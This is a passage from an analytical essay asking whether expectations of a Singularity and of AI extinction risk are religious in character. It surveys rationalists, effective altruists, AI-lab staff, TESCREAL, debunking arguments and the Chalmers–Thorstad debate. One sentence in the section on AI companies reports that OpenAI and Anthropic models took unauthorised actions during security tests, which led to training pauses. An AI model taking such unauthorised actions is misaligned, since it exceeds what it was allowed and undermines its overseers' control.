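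Fabulich, who had praised Lanier's summary a week earlier, accepted most of the six beliefs but qualified nearly all of them. He didn't think memes explain most human thought. He considered the belief about Moore's law false in 2000 and expected it to become true only when a computer had human-level intelligence, with the Singularity following some time later. He also allowed that intelligence might be fundamentally hard to improve, in which case the Singularity wouldn't come soon and immortality would arrive gradually. His two posts show that an enthusiast could belong to the list without treating the Singularity as settled, though they are too few to establish what its members generally thought.

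Fabulich was least flexible about physics. He argued that a scientific theory must make precise quantitative predictions, that a computer can simulate anything that does, and that no discovery could therefore show the laws of physics to be uncomputable. Scientists, he said, would reject such a claim "out of hand". His argument is mistaken because a rule can be precise and still have consequences that no program can work out. For example, no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Lanier's complaint about dogma seems fair here, though the dogma concerns the nature of physical law, not AI timelines.

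### From Singularitarians to rationalists

Some enthusiasts who wanted to bring about the Singularity called themselves Singularitarians. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, quotes the phrase as evidence that AI replaced an industry's interest in means with an interest in ultimate ends. The phrase supports that claim only for the young Yudkowsky. He later turned against building superintelligence, which he still believes is possible but now expects to kill everyone.

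Singularitarians also discussed a "Sysop", short for systems operator, an AI that would look after the world much as an administrator looks after a computer network. In 2002 one of them, Mitchell Howe, explained that it wouldn't be a god because it would expect no worship, would take orders from mortals, hadn't created the universe, and might never exist. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who quotes him in *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), thinks that futurists like Howe were uncomfortable with how well the Sysop filled the role usually given to God. They may have been, but few believers say their god may never exist, and the other differences Howe listed are also real.

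Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, usually known as rationalists. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the forum discusses AI risk, reports that 67.1% of members are atheists, 56.5% work in computing, and 63.9% judge actions by their consequences. It also reports an average IQ of 134, but cautions that only a quarter of respondents gave one. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and established members' votes count for more than new members' votes. These rules keep out bad arguments but may also keep out good ones that start from unfamiliar assumptions, a risk most academic journals share.

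### Effective altruists and accelerationists

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many began with global poverty and, for example, paid for pills against parasitic worms in Kenya. Others became longtermists, who hold that people in the distant future matter a great deal because there may be so many of them. If the future could contain ten trillion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives on average, more than most charities could hope to save. Berkey, an early effective altruist, told the student magazine 34th Street (2026) that from this point of view global poverty becomes "a rounding error". He and others like him ended up far from the centre of a movement they had helped to start.

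The calculation isn't specific to AI. It led longtermists to worry about pandemics as early as 2014, and before COVID-19 the funder Coefficient Giving donated $40 million to research on preparing for one. To put AI first, an effective altruist also has to believe that machines may soon become capable enough to endanger everyone, and that people can do something about it now. Some don't, and *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with members, found through the movement's own online groups, who thought the risk was small. Because the invitation asked for doubters, the interviews can't show how common they are, but they do show that people can belong to the movement without believing in the danger.

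Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some call themselves "effective accelerationists", a play on "effective altruists", the name of their opponents. They often share the effective altruists' high expectations of AI but think delay is the greater danger, because people die each year that better medicine is delayed. The disagreement can be bitter even among colleagues. When people from a single forecasting organisation turned out to be behind a new AI start-up, *casebash's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a massive burning of the commons". The post argued that forecasters need to work with people who are less worried about AI, but can't do so if those people use what they learn to speed up its development.

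### Inside the AI companies

Members of all these groups work at the companies that build AI, alongside many people who belong to none of them. The events that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 are the best recent evidence that some staff at these companies mean what they say about extinction, which outsiders often doubt.

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. Hubinger, the colleague who backed him in public, added that the company had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate of the risk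 of extinction covered "the next decade", a longer period than the "this decade" that Gilman attributed to him. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These statements are hard to explain as advertising for the power of the product, though that motive may explain some executives' speeches about danger. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach two trillion dollars. Coxon gave up his job there, and his colleagues told prospective investors that their employer didn't know how to control what it was trying to build. People rarely do such things to sell a product. Coxon's resignation is the stronger evidence because he gave up more.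 The others stayed, perhaps because they believed a less careful company would otherwise take the lead, or because they enjoyed the work and the salary.

Four people are too few to represent several thousand, and Marks's remark about senior staff is only an impression. A letter from July 2026 gives a better idea of numbers. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories from the leading companies, and Nolan counts more than 1,300. But the letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and a person could sign that without expecting AI to kill people. The companies' behaviour is mixed too. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during security tests, yet OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

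The size of Coxon's audience shows little about whether he was right. His post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had turned against new data centres between Sharma's post and Coxon's. He also cites the "availability cascade" of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

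According to an insider's essay in The Free Press (2026), people at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area joke that AI researchers are "building God". The writer has never met anyone who means it literally, and explains the joke as shorthand for how powerful later systems might become, unlike inventions such as social media. The essay describes AI workers as mostly lapsed or never religious, with full lives and no obvious need for a new faith.

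The writer is well placed to know what the joke means among friends. The claim that AI workers are less religious than other Americans is plausible, but the essay gives no figures for it. The writer also concedes that the joke refers to something that might eventually be "functionally omniscient or omnipotent". The writer therefore denies that these people worship anything or expect anything supernatural, but does not deny that their expectations are enormous.

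### People who do mean it literally

A few people have founded actual religions around AI. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, set up Way of the Future to promote the worship of a godhead based on artificial intelligence. It attracted far more press attention than worshippers. He closed it after a few years and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

The Turing Church has a fuller doctrine, which its co-founder Giulio Prisco set out in *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018), a book Singler examines. Prisco expects humanity to "build Gods, become Gods, and resurrect the dead". He describes a Natural God that would develop out of intelligent life within the universe and gradually gain complete mastery of space and time. A second kind of god runs the universe as a computer simulation, from outside it. Prisco borrows freely from Mormonism and Buddhism, and he complains that many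 transhumanists react badly to anything that sounds like religion. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, the church has no altar or steeple, but it has a Discord server, a Facebook page and a newsletter.

Prisco had to argue with other transhumanists about making transhumanism a religion, so it was not already one in the ordinary sense. His complaint is good evidence that many transhumanists don't see themselves as religious, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

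The Zizians, an extreme offshoot of another kind, were a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, on the edge of the Bay Area rationalist scene. US authorities have linked people in the group to several killings between 2022 and 2025. The group is poor evidence about rationalists in general, because people have heard of it only through the violence, and it is the most extreme case among many thousands of readers of the same websites, most of whom have never hurt anyone. The group had also fallen out with the rationalists' own institutions, and police arrested several members in 2019 at a protest against one of those institutions. A better test would compare the rate of violence among rationalists with the rate among other people of the same age and background, but there are too few cases to do this.

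The same caution applies to the April 2026 attack on the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the attack to the same writings about AI doom that had inspired Altman to found OpenAI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the attack "unequivocally". If Transformer is right, the same writings influenced the founder of an AI company, peaceful protesters and a violent attacker, so they can't by themselves explain what any of these people did.

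### What researchers found among believers

Journalists can establish what a named person said or did, but they go where something dramatic has happened. Ethnographers spend long periods with a group or follow its conversations, so they can find out how people join and what the group's words mean to its members.

The fullest study of people who work on AI safety is critical of them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines their online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that these sustain a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company, and spends her evenings reading safety research on the same forums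 that recruited her. Shazeda Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that her team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, since disgraced, paid for much of the work on AI safety.

Studying institutions in this way can show how a belief spreads and who funds it, but not how many people follow the imaginary student's path or whether the belief is true. Cancer researchers also train together, compete for the same grants and all believe their subject is important, but strangers check their results, which protects them from fooling one another.

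AI safety research may get too little outside checking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks at some length. This was a pilot with a single coder and no comparison group of other AI papers, and with such a small sample the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. The papers' openness about their limitations is not quite what one would expect of a dogmatic sect, even though few outsiders seem to be testing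 their claims.

Ahmed also interviewed people who work on alignment. She found most of them "very earnest", and not all of them called themselves effective altruists or longtermists. Her judgment of their earnestness carries more weight than a supporter's would because she regards much of the subject as hype. Years earlier, some acquaintances wearing effective altruism merchandise had told her that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. Their remarks suggest that some people come for the company as much as for the doctrine, as some people do at church. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. The interviewer adjusted the questions as the interviews went on and asked the experts not to defer to other people's opinions. They disagreed with one another more than an outsider might have expected.

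Anthropologists have spent more time with people who hope to live forever. Farman studied people who arrange to have their bodies or brains frozen, scientists trying to extend life, and enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. He also visited the funeral homes, insurers and lawyers who help define when a life has ended. The resulting book is *On Not Dying* (2020). In a review titled *Biopolitics In Extremis*, Langford finds it more an analysis of how secular people think about death than an ethnography of freezing people. According to Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, Farman is careful to say that he hasn't written an ethnography of Silicon Valley. A critic can therefore cite him on secular hopes of immortality, but not on what engineers at AI companies believe.

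For *Freeze, die, come to life*, Bernstein (2015) did fieldwork among Russian transhumanists, some of whom planned to move their minds into robot bodies. She found disputes about religion within the movement as well as between the movement and the Russian Orthodox Church. An outsider who calls the whole movement religious or secular is therefore taking a side in an argument its members haven't settled.

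### Blessings and surveys

Singler's own study concerns a much wider public. She collected 181 Twitter posts from September 2014 to October 2019 in which people said they were "blessed by the algorithm", and sorted them by hand into seven types. Some users were pleased that a video had done well or that Spotify had recommended good songs. Others were drivers or couriers whose app had sent them profitable work. The largest group, 54 posts, announced the blessing only in general terms. Only 26 of the 181, or about 14%, contained specifically religious elements such as altars or praying hands, counting posts she placed in two types at once. She found only seven posts about being "cursed" by the algorithm.

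Singler recognises that many of the posts were jokes, but she argues that jokes and metaphors can still shape how people think, and that they give new religious movements something to build on. That is plausible, since a driver whose income depends on a system he can't inspect might really come to think it has moods. But we can't tell from the posts what their writers believed, and Singler says it would take a much larger offline study to show any effect on public opinion. The algorithms were also ordinary ones for recommending songs and assigning taxi rides, so thanking one for a good day doesn't imply that a person expects a Singularity.

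Surveys can show how common an opinion is if the sample is good and respondents understand the question as the researchers do. *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology* (Latzer, Festic and colleagues, 2025) reports on a representative sample of 1,078 Swiss internet users aged 14 and over. A polling firm questioned them online between June and August 2025, according to the University of Zurich's *Generative AI is Taking Over Everyday Life in Switzerland* (2025). In the most widely reported result, 45% expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the researchers defined as general-purpose AI superior to people in almost all areas of life. SRF described this as belief in a coming superintelligence. Of those who expected AGI, 59% thought it would come within five years, or about 27% of the whole sample.

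The researchers count this expectation as a transhumanist belief, but their other results suggest that it is mostly something else. Respondents were much less likely to hold the beliefs that come closer to a doctrine of salvation:

| Belief | Share of Swiss internet users |
| --- | --- |
| AGI will emerge | 45% |
| Converging technologies can develop human abilities further | 21% |
| They can surpass biological evolution | 19% |
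| People have a moral duty to use them | 14% |
| They can solve almost all of society's problems | 8% |

Of all respondents, 45% expected AGI but only 8% expected technology to solve almost everything, so at least four in five of those who expected AGI didn't hold the broader belief. 60% of all respondents thought AGI would be bad for humanity. Most of these people were making a forecast about machines, and a pessimistic one. Regular users of AI were more likely than others to expect AGI, by 55% to 38%. They may be more enchanted with the technology, or they may have seen more of what it can do.

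The survey also looked for signs of what Latzer calls a "digital everyday religion". It found that 28% of respondents considered regular use of their favourite services an integral part of the day, and that 25% began and ended the day with them, but both descriptions also fit secular habits such as brushing one's teeth. It also found that 23% felt a "higher instance" controlled the suggestions they received, though a respondent could have agreed while thinking only of a company such as Google. The 8% to 16% who reported experiences beyond the everyday are more interesting, but the figures don't link those experiences to any belief about the future of AI.

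### TESCREAL

The most ambitious attempt to treat these communities as a single movement comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe and remake it.) Gebru and Torres (2024) published their argument in the journal First Monday, in the same special issue as the study by Ahmed and her colleagues. It runs roughly as follows:

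1. The seven movements share origins, members and ideals, and so form one "bundle".
2. Their ideals go back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
3. The eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.
4. The bundle supplies much of the motive for building AGI.
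5. As a result, that movement produces systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps it to escape blame.

The links between the groups are real. Yudkowsky himself connects the Singularitarians, the rationalists and the debate over AI risk, and many effective altruists read LessWrong. The eugenic ancestry is also partly real, since Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Meghan O'Gieblyn traced Huxley's transhumanism back to the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin. Both accounts can be correct because a movement has many ancestors, and a critic who wants to discredit it can choose the most embarrassing one.

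History can't establish that prejudices remain widespread, because that is a claim about living people. Ahmed objects to passages in *Superintelligence* about selecting embryos for particular traits. Those passages do show that a central author was interested in the subject, but finding out how common such attitudes are would take a survey of people who build AGI, with other engineers for comparison. Globaïa, which publishes a simplified guide to the seven movements, sensibly cautions that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements.

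The bundle also includes people who are trying to stop one another. Yudkowsky wants to prevent some of his early readers from building superintelligent AI. Berkey, who cares about global poverty, watched longtermists take over his movement. One effective altruist may work at Anthropic while another protests outside. A description that fits all of them can't be used to predict what any of them will do about AI.

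A defender of Gebru and Torres could reply that Catholics and Protestants fought wars while sharing most of a creed. The defender could say that protesters and AI lab researchers likewise both believe that AGI is possible, that it may come soon, and that the whole future depends on it. Many of them do, but much of what they share is a factual belief about machines. Opponents often share factual beliefs without sharing an ideology. For example, an oil company and the campaigners against its new well both believe that there is oil under the sea.

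The reply works better against people who share values as well as factual beliefs, such as those who think that a future of trillions of digital minds would justify great sacrifices now. Some longtermists think something like this, and Gebru and Torres are entitled to ask who would make the sacrifices. They advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures, and to stop trying to build one machine that can do everything. An engineer could accept that advice without accepting any of the history, because nobody can test a machine on every job people might give it.

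## Whether religious roots count against a forecast

Suppose the critics are right, and the expectation of a Singularity did grow out of the hope of heaven. A forecaster still has to decide what to do with that fact. Critics who think it discredits the expectation are making a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified by pointing to what caused it. They rarely write the argument out, but it needs something like these steps:

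1. People expect the Singularity because it answers a wish for transcendence or a fear of death.
2. That cause doesn't track the truth. It would produce the same expectation whether or not a Singularity was coming.
3. The people who expect it have no sufficient independent evidence.
4. So their belief is unjustified.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an unjustified belief can be true. Someone who bets on a horse because she likes its name has no good reason to expect it to win, but the horse may still win.

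### Hope, dread and importance

Geraci states a strong form of the first premise when he writes that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds results from "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot offers a psychological version in "Software Immortals", her chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012). She draws on terror management theory, which holds that people want to live, know they will die, and relieve the resulting terror by believing in immortality and in powerful protectors. On this account, the Singularity can serve as a new way to relieve that terror. Proudfoot adds in a footnote that this does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis.

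Wishful thinking should produce beliefs that people would like to be true. That explanation fits Kurzweil, who has fifty boxes of his father's papers. It fits poorly for Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and for Jacob Coxon, who quit his job at Anthropic over the same fear.

Critics can reply that a frightening belief can still meet a need. A person who believes that history may end within ten years, and that few others have noticed, can feel that their own life is very important. Religions have also taught people to fear hell, which hardly anyone wishes for.

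That reply is plausible, but it makes the first premise hard to test. If the need for comfort explains optimistic forecasts and the need to feel important explains pessimistic ones, then some psychological need can explain almost any forecast, even the forecast that nothing much will happen, which reassures people who like their jobs. A critic would have to show that the expectation rises and falls with the need. For example, forecasters might predict an earlier date after a bereavement, or their predicted dates might fall within their own lifetimes.

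Moods affect some of these opinions. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, attributes the difference between techno-optimists and techno-pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". But both groups expect very powerful AI and disagree about whether it will be good for people. Hinton's mood may explain why he fears such machines, but not why he thinks engineers can build them.

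### The stopped clock

Even if the first premise were true of every believer, inferring that the Singularity won't happen would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring, despite its unreliable source, because it explained how benzene behaves.

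People who dislike the idea of a Singularity can also reject the argument from its religious roots. When the novelist Charles Stross traced transhumanism back to Nikolai Fedorov, LessWrong readers discussed his essay under the title *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*. One of them, who described himself as less sympathetic to transhumanism than others there, found the history interesting but called the argument guilt by association.

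A belief's origins do matter when it has no other support. Suppose a man looks at a clock, reads a quarter past three, and then learns that the clock stopped last week. The news removes his reason to believe that it is a quarter past three, without giving him any reason to believe that it isn't. If he has also just heard the church bell strike the quarter, the news should weaken his belief much less.

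People may also look for evidence because they hope for a particular result, and the evidence can still be sound. A woman whose mother died of cancer may become a cancer researcher because she wants a cure, but her wish doesn't affect whether the tumours in her mice shrink. The wish is dangerous if it affects which mice she counts, as Kurzweil's may have affected his lists of milestones. Someone who doesn't share the wish can correct for this by counting the mice again.

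### What it costs to ignore the believers

Forecasters can use Bayes's theorem to work out how much a successful debunking should change a forecast. Yudkowsky, in his interview with Scientific American, called the theorem a kind of second law of thermodynamics for thinking. In its simplest form, the forecaster starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

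The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, a forecaster gives odds of 1 to 4 that machines will do nearly all AI research within ten years. She then studies test results and prices, which she judges six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Finally, she learns that many informed people believe the claim, which she judges four times as likely if the claim is true.

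| What she counts | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Direct evidence (ratio 6) | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Direct evidence and believers' testimony (ratio 4) | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Direct evidence, testimony discounted to a ratio of 1.5 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Direct evidence cut to a ratio of 2, no testimony | 2 to 4 | 33% |

If a critic persuades her that the believers would believe anyway, their testimony gets a ratio of 1 and her estimate falls from 86% back to 60%. The direct evidence still stands, so to move her below 60% the critic has to show that something is wrong with the tests or the prices, perhaps that enthusiasts selected them, as in the last row.

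The calculation assumes that the testimony adds something to the direct evidence. If the believers are only repeating the test results she has already counted, a ratio of 4 was too high, whatever their religious feelings. Debunking matters more to people who can't judge the evidence themselves. A reader who knows only that clever people in San Francisco are worried relies almost entirely on testimony, and has good reason to ask why they are worried.

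### The charge of fideism

The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise, that believers have no sufficient evidence of their own. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) defend this premise in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They recognise three standards for holding beliefs about things that are both weighty and unseen. Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument. Empiricists require direct perception of the being or event in question. Fideists believe without evidence, or even against it, as Kierkegaard recommended to Christians. They argue that no sound argument or perceived fact supports belief in the Singularity, so those who believe in it are fideists.

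The first two standards, taken strictly, would rule out most useful forecasts. An engineer who finds cracks in a dam and warns the town below can't prove that the dam will burst, and she can't perceive an event that hasn't happened. She reasons from the cracks, the water level and what happened to other dams. The Bringsjords allow milder versions of each standard, and their moderate rationalist needs only one "evident" argument. The engineer probably has one, but a believer in the Singularity might too, so the believer's forecast has to be judged on the quality of the argument for it.

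The Bringsjords and Paul Bello took up that task in their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, where they attack Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. They suppose that human minds have powers beyond those of any standard computer and that engineers build AI only from standard computers, in which case AI can never reach the human level. Nobody can rule this out, so the premise isn't certain, but it can still be very probable. To show that it's improbable, they would need evidence that minds have such powers. Chalmers also has an answer to such evidence. His argument doesn't require AI to be a standard computer, so if brains exploit some exotic physical process, engineers may learn to exploit it too.

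A commenter in the same LessWrong thread objected that if the Bringsjords think the Singularity improbable, they should simply argue against it. They did so in part in 2011, when they pointed out that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of any computing machine" that tries to converse. This was fair at the time, but language models now converse far better than toddlers do, so the comparison has begun to favor the Singularity's proponents. The change shows that evidence could bear on the belief all along, though it doesn't establish that a Singularity is coming.

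In his reply to the chapter, in the same book, Vinge agreed that nobody can prove much about future engineering. He thought planners should consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. He also didn't mind if some of the people involved were fideists, because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less.

Fideism is a way of holding a belief, and two people can hold the same belief in different ways. Matthew Bailey, who was also writing about the Singularity and religion, commented under the Bringsjords' abstract that many who "preach" the Singularity accept it on faith, while others study it as a possible event.

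### Software immortals

The third premise is a stronger objection to the hope of living forever as software, which is Proudfoot's main subject. She calls this hope "techno-supernaturalism" and compares its promises with older ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a posthuman joy beyond anything people can imagine. Moses Maimonides, a twelfth-century rabbi, described the bliss of the world to come in similar terms and said that no living person could understand it. If nobody can say what the bliss consists of, it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have for it.

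Her more damaging objection concerns identity. Suppose technicians copy a woman's brain after her death and run one copy on the internet and another in a robot on a distant planet. If a person is a pattern, the woman is the same person as each copy, so the copies must be the same person as each other, even though they are in different places and will soon have different memories. Moravec accepts that active copies become different people as their experiences diverge, which makes the contradiction harder to avoid.

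Proudfoot tries to help the patternists with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The woman might be identical to each copy to degree 0.5, while the copies are not identical to each other at all. This removes the formal contradiction but doesn't explain what it would mean for a person to half survive.

Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, yet he keeps his patternism "despite these dilemmas". Proudfoot calls this faith, because Kurzweil goes on believing something that appears to him to be false. That is a little harsh, since scientists often keep a good theory despite an unsolved problem. But a good scientific theory has successful predictions in its favor, and patternism has none.

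So Kurzweil's predictions about machines could all be right even if he is wrong about who will live for ever. Proudfoot also criticises forecasts of capability, for example by pointing out that Gordon Moore's projections concerned chips and give no reason to expect thought to speed up at the same rate. This engineering objection would be just as strong if every futurist were an atheist with no fear of death.

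### A case that needs no faith

Chalmers has a personal stake in the Singularity. He doubts he will live to see it, and he has said he hopes a later AI will rebuild him from brain scans, books and videos. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on this hope, so people who don't share the hope can still check the argument.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A sceptic can answer that evolution was extremely lucky, or that its history was too complicated to repeat.

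The step from human-level AI to something cleverer depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because improving the process doesn't produce cleverer children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, the method behind today's large models, probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

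The last step, to machines far beyond any human, depends on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers. But if the gain halves each time, the total gain never gets much past 21%. Chalmers himself calls this possibility perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. He also shows that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It could start from programming ability, provided that systems that program better can create systems that program better still, and that other abilities improve along with programming.

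His forecast is too cautious to sound like prophecy. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He admitted that each AI method had begun with optimistic predictions and led to disappointment, and he quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God".

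The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011) asked *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* An argument like Chalmers's allows many answers. Someone who gives each of the three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 51%. At 50% each, the conclusion gets 12.5%, and at 20% each it gets less than 1%. People can reach any of these estimates without faith, and they can argue about the numbers.

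### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. But he denies that there is good reason to expect the long period of accelerating growth that would carry them far beyond it.

He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. In the invented example, he would therefore begin at much longer odds. A forecaster who starts at odds of 1 to 99 reaches only about 6% after the same direct evidence that took the other forecaster to 60%.

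Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond where the stupid fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. He thinks this happened because the remaining problems are harder, not because of the people working on them, so machines would face the same difficulty. Any part of AI research that machines can't speed up also limits how fast the whole can go. Physical limits matter too, since chips overheat and factories take years to build.

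Rapid growth often stops for reasons like these. A well-known model published in 1960 fitted the growth of the world's population up to then and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now about eight billion.

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers's main example is also good. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability explains why Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of a field, when easy ideas remained, can't show that growth will continue for many generations. Besides, some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

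Other parts of his case are less secure. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings. But on the usual chess scale, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. As Chalmers had noted, whether progress looks linear or explosive can depend on how it is measured.

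Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion either, because the number of researchers may grow. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *L* the amount of research effort, and suppose *A* grows at a proportional rate of *L*/*A*^β, where β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If AI does the research and *L* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(1−β), which increases with *A* if β is below one.

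If β = 0.5 and the technology becomes four times as good, its growth rate would halve with a fixed human team but double with a machine workforce that had also quadrupled. With β = 1.5, growth would slow in both cases. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. His bottlenecks are a more serious problem for these models, because a machine workforce needs chips, electricity and experiments to work on.

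Chalmers shows that believers can have a case that doesn't depend on faith, so the third premise isn't true of all believers. Thorstad shows that the last step of that case needs much more support than Chalmers gave it. Thorstad's objections barely affect the first step, human-level AI, which is the only step many forecasts depend on.

### The same argument against sceptics

Sceptics also have wishes about whether machines can think, and Turing described some of them in 1950 when he answered a list of objections to the idea. The "theological" objection was that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. The "heads in the sand" objection was that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people had better hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought the second objection was too insubstantial to need refuting, and that consolation would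 be more suitable. He expected the objection to appeal most to intellectuals, because they value thinking so highly.

One can turn these feelings into a second debunking argument. People doubt that machines will match them because they want human beings to be special or want to keep their jobs. Those wishes would produce the doubt whether or not it was correct. Unless the doubters have enough independent evidence, their doubt is unjustified.

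This argument fails against Thorstad for the same reason the original fails against Chalmers. The drug figures are the same whether Thorstad dreads the machines or longs for them. Michael Anissimov, who answered the Bringsjords and Bello in *Singularity Hypotheses*, suspected them of human exceptionalism, the conviction that people have something no machine could have. He pointed out that people had once been equally sure they were separate from the animals. He may have been right about their motives, but his better reply was that decades of cognitive science favour treating the brain as an ordinary, if massively parallel, computer.

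Exceptionalists have a poor record, and so do AI optimists, as Chalmers admitted. A forecaster can use these records to decide how far to trust each side's testimony, but she has to do this for both sides. Suppose the forecaster in the example also hears from sceptics and gives their testimony a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Her probability falls from 86% to 75%. If she then discards only the believers' testimony, it falls to 43%, well below the 60% that her direct evidence supports. If she discards both sides' testimony, it returns to 60%.

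### What the believers say

Some enthusiasts hardly mind the comparison with religion. According to Fisher and Severini, when asked in a documentary whether God exists, Kurzweil answered, "Not yet". In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) agrees with Bailey that the Singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views. Someone who believes in the Singularity and is also religious can give up either belief and keep the other.

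Yudkowsky has long replied that nobody can settle what machines will do by psychoanalysing the people who make predictions about them. He is right about machines, but his reply doesn't help a reader decide whether to take his word for something. The blogger Scott Alexander has made the related point that a critic can make almost any movement with a cause and a community look like a religion. Since this is so of both true and false causes, the resemblance doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

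Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts more of the criticism than either of them. In a 2024 essay he objected to people in AI who talk as though they were prophets leading others to salvation, and in a 2026 essay he warned against treating the risks of AI in a quasi-religious way. He still expects very powerful AI soon, with enormous benefits and serious dangers. His position is consistent, because a person can drop the religious tone and keep the forecast. But he runs one of the companies racing to build this AI, so a critic may fairly ask how far he has dropped the religious tone himself.

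## How views about mind and history enter capability forecasts

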